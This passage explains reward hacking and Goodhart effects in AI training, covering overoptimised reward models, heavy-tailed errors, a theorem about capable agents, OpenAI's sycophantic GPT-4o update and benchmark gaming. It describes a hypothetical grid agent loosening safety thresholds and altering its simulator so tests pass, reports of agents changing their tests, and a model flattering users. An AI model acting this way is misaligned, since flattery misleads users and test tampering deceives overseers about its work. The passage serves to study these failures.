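They derive this from a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of m draws is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly with m. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the ratings can identify at most the best of 2M. The divergence K separately limits the gain, which can't exceed √(2K) standard deviations even with a perfect reward model. For the best of 64, that limit is about 2.5 standard deviations.

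The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. But plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the data for that proxy don't show which of the two fits better. In the tests on the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better.

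Ratings have steeply diminishing returns. By the formula alone, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit by at most 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means choosing among about ten times as many answers. Developers can use this to decide how fast to raise the limit, but not where to start, because the starting point depends on how well ratings of one question carry over to others. Aouad and colleagues used no human ratings, and they reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model by reinforcement learning.

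### Rare, very large errors

Whether more pressure helps or harms depends largely on the proxy's largest errors. Suppose the quality of answers follows a standard normal distribution. One reward model scores each answer as its quality plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. Another scores 999 in 1,000 answers exactly right but overrates the remaining one, which is of average quality. The overrating is so large and varies so much that the most overrated answer wins whenever any overrated answers are present. The table gives the winner's average quality.

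| Answers to choose from | Normal errors | Rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

The second reward model is better for choosing among 64 answers. Among 5,000, it is hardly better than picking at random, because almost every batch contains an answer that it scores too highly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the correlation between goal and measure changes among the highest-scoring options. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the correlation reaches zero, so further selection is useless but does no harm. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential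 curve. If the errors follow a power law and have a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation can become negative, in which case further selection makes things worse.

For such errors, they give the rough rule that keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

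Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model diverges from the starting model, hoping to keep it where the score is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of the starting model's answers by 1,000 points. If training makes such answers one in a hundred, the average score rises by 10 points. The divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than that produced by generating two answers and choosing the better one. With a heavy tail, there are always more extreme errors to exploit. The score can therefore grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero and the answers get no better than the starting model's.

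The proof shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and his co-authors think it more likely that training would raise score and divergence together. They also checked the scores of two public reward models for heavy tails, and most of the scores looked roughly normal. When they searched for inputs with extreme scores, the best one was so improbable that writing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. So the worst case didn't seem to apply to these two models, although a different search might have found worse inputs.

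### When errors depend on the answer

Many of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is hard to believe. A reward model is most accurate on answers like those people rated, and it probably makes particular errors on particular kinds of answer. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably aren't independent. They don't assume independence in their proof about the divergence penalty, but they do in their reassuring result, which is that weakening the penalty makes the answers as good as you like if the errors also have light tails.

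A small example shows how easily the reassurance fails. Let quality be standard normal and the error normal with variance 4. An answer that scores 10 then has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 20 has an expected quality of 4. Now suppose the reward model becomes perfectly accurate about every answer whose quality is above 1 or below −1, and makes the same errors as before on the rest. The reward model is more accurate overall, but an answer that scores 10 or 20 is now almost certainly an overrated answer of middling quality, and its expected quality stays below 1 however high the score.

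El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but very large errors are most common among very bad options. Selecting hard enough for a high score then picks the worst possible options. Their example is theoretical, but something like it could happen if the most overrated answers were persuasive and false.

### A theorem about very capable agents

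In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In their example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid, and the operator rewards it for keeping outages low and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could reduce them by loosening the safety thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less capable agent couldn't do this and would at worst cause minor problems.

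They call a result catastrophic if its value to people falls below a threshold v. The threshold lies between the value of leaving things alone and the much lower value of letting a capable agent pursue an arbitrary objective. Let w be that lower value plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. To avoid catastrophe on average, the objective must contain at least

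(1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

bits of information about what people want. The part in brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the agent may not be able to reach the outcome people would like best, so the objective must also cover the alternatives.

The theorem assumes that the agent understands its environment completely and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. It also assumes that the outcomes the agent can reach are no better or worse than others, and that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad is no evidence about any other.

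Whether the required amount is impossibly large depends on the numbers. With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p = one in a million, it is about 4 million bits. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which a large company could probably afford. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, though they are illustrations rather than measurements. They suggest that describing one outcome for the grid software might take terabytes, and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

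The assumption of independent values matters most, because people and reward models both generalise. Someone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes are divided into groups that each have a single value. They expect this to help little because they assume that a whole group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. But if people could describe one broad group of good outcomes that the agent could almost always reach, p would be close to 1 and the formula would require only a few bits. The theorem is a good reason not to let a very capable agent maximise a short list of measurements, but it doesn't show how much the danger would shrink with better generalisation.

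They also prove, more hopefully, that however little information people can supply, there is some objective for which a limited amount of optimization is better than none.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It praised users too readily, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

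OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, although each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

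Invented numbers show how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer gets 1.0 from the main signal and 0.2 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.66. If both signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. Training then favors the flattering answer, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

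The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, including those of the model's behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was weak evidence because it was judged partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the company had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of frankness would have passed.

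Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, had said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were hard to quantify, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on the scores.

OpenAI later said it would add tests for flattery, let some users try new versions earlier, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to stopping releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials looked good. In its first statement, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is probably closer to the goal but takes longer to measure.

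### Benchmark scores as proxies for ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers and buyers use the score as a proxy for what a model can do on their own tasks. The score can mislead them even when the scoring is automatic and the answers are clear.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write like a lawyer. The reward counted legal citations, legal jargon and total words, and did not depend on whether an answer was correct. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from a legal benchmark.

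| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Share with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Share correct among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Lost knowledge of law would not explain the model's score of 7 percent in the first row, because guessing gives about 50 percent on yes-or-no questions. The researchers limited each response to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked for the answer at the end. The reward favoured responses longer than this limit, so the model usually ran out of space before it reached the answer. It may also have learned to avoid committing itself, and a test with a higher limit would help to distinguish the two causes. The 65.7 percent is based on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability.

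A benchmark can also overstate ability. If a model can solve 60 percent of new problems but saw the answers to 30 percent of the benchmark in training, it will score about 72 percent. Faulty scoring can understate ability. If the scoring rejects every correct solution to a tenth of the problems, a model that solves everything properly will score 90 percent. A higher score suggests that the model has learned something about the scoring rather than the task.

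Models that write and run software can interfere with the scoring. Marklund and colleagues cite reports of agents that changed the tests their code was supposed to pass. An evaluator who catches this must decide how to count it. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, passes 20 by cheating, and fails 30. Its score is 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 50 percent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 percent if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. The last figure is probably too high, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve. The 50 percent may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the 20 tasks if cheating had been impossible. An evaluator who publishes only one of these figures hides the effect of this choice, which can be larger than the difference between two competing models.

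Even a fair benchmark measures a model before people start using it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of a video recommendation system that gradually changes what its users want to watch. A test on old records can't detect this change, because the records come from users the system hadn't yet influenced.

### Remedies in training

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty on divergence had about the same effect as stopping sooner. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Sahoo and Shenk also used a weak divergence penalty, which didn't prevent the collapse.

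Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find in advance the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need to set a limit on principle. This is too strong as a general claim, because Gao and colleagues did predict how the gold score would fall. But they could measure the gold score whenever they liked, whereas a company has to ask people. If its raters are easily impressed, the company may optimise past the peak in quality without noticing.

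Another option is to use the chi-squared divergence, Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), which is much more sensitive to rare answers becoming common. In the example with an error of 1,000 points, it is about 100, compared with 0.08 nats for the usual measure. Limiting it also limits the average error, which can grow by at most the square root of the divergence times the error's standard deviation under the starting model. But the limit makes it just as hard for training to turn a rare but excellent answer into a common one.

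Developers can also train several reward models and use the average or the lowest of their scores. If three reward models each overrate one answer in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will overrate the same answer only once in a billion. If they learned the same mistake from the same ratings, all three will still overrate one answer in 1,000. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles, or deliberately cautious scores, reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

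Fresh ratings deal more directly with extremal failure. The developer trains the language model for a while, asks people to rate its new answers, trains a new reward model on those ratings and continues. The reward model then learns from the kind of answers it has to score. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the training into k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by βd ln k. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.4 standard deviations. They didn't test this, and it assumes α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh ratings also don't correct the raters' own errors. For example, the thumbs-up clicks in the GPT-4o update came from real users, and collecting more of them would not have made the model less flattering.

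A rubric, a list of written criteria, can correct for some of the raters' habits. For example, it can require an answer to point out a mistake in the user's question, which a user might not reward. But training on a rubric doesn't reward anything the rubric leaves out. Sahoo and Shenk's reward was in effect a very poor rubric, and they recommend adding a term for a correct answer, or at least for giving any answer. They also found that checking the form of citations was no protection, because every case name they extracted from the trained model's responses looked plausible, so somebody has to look up the cases to find out whether they exist.
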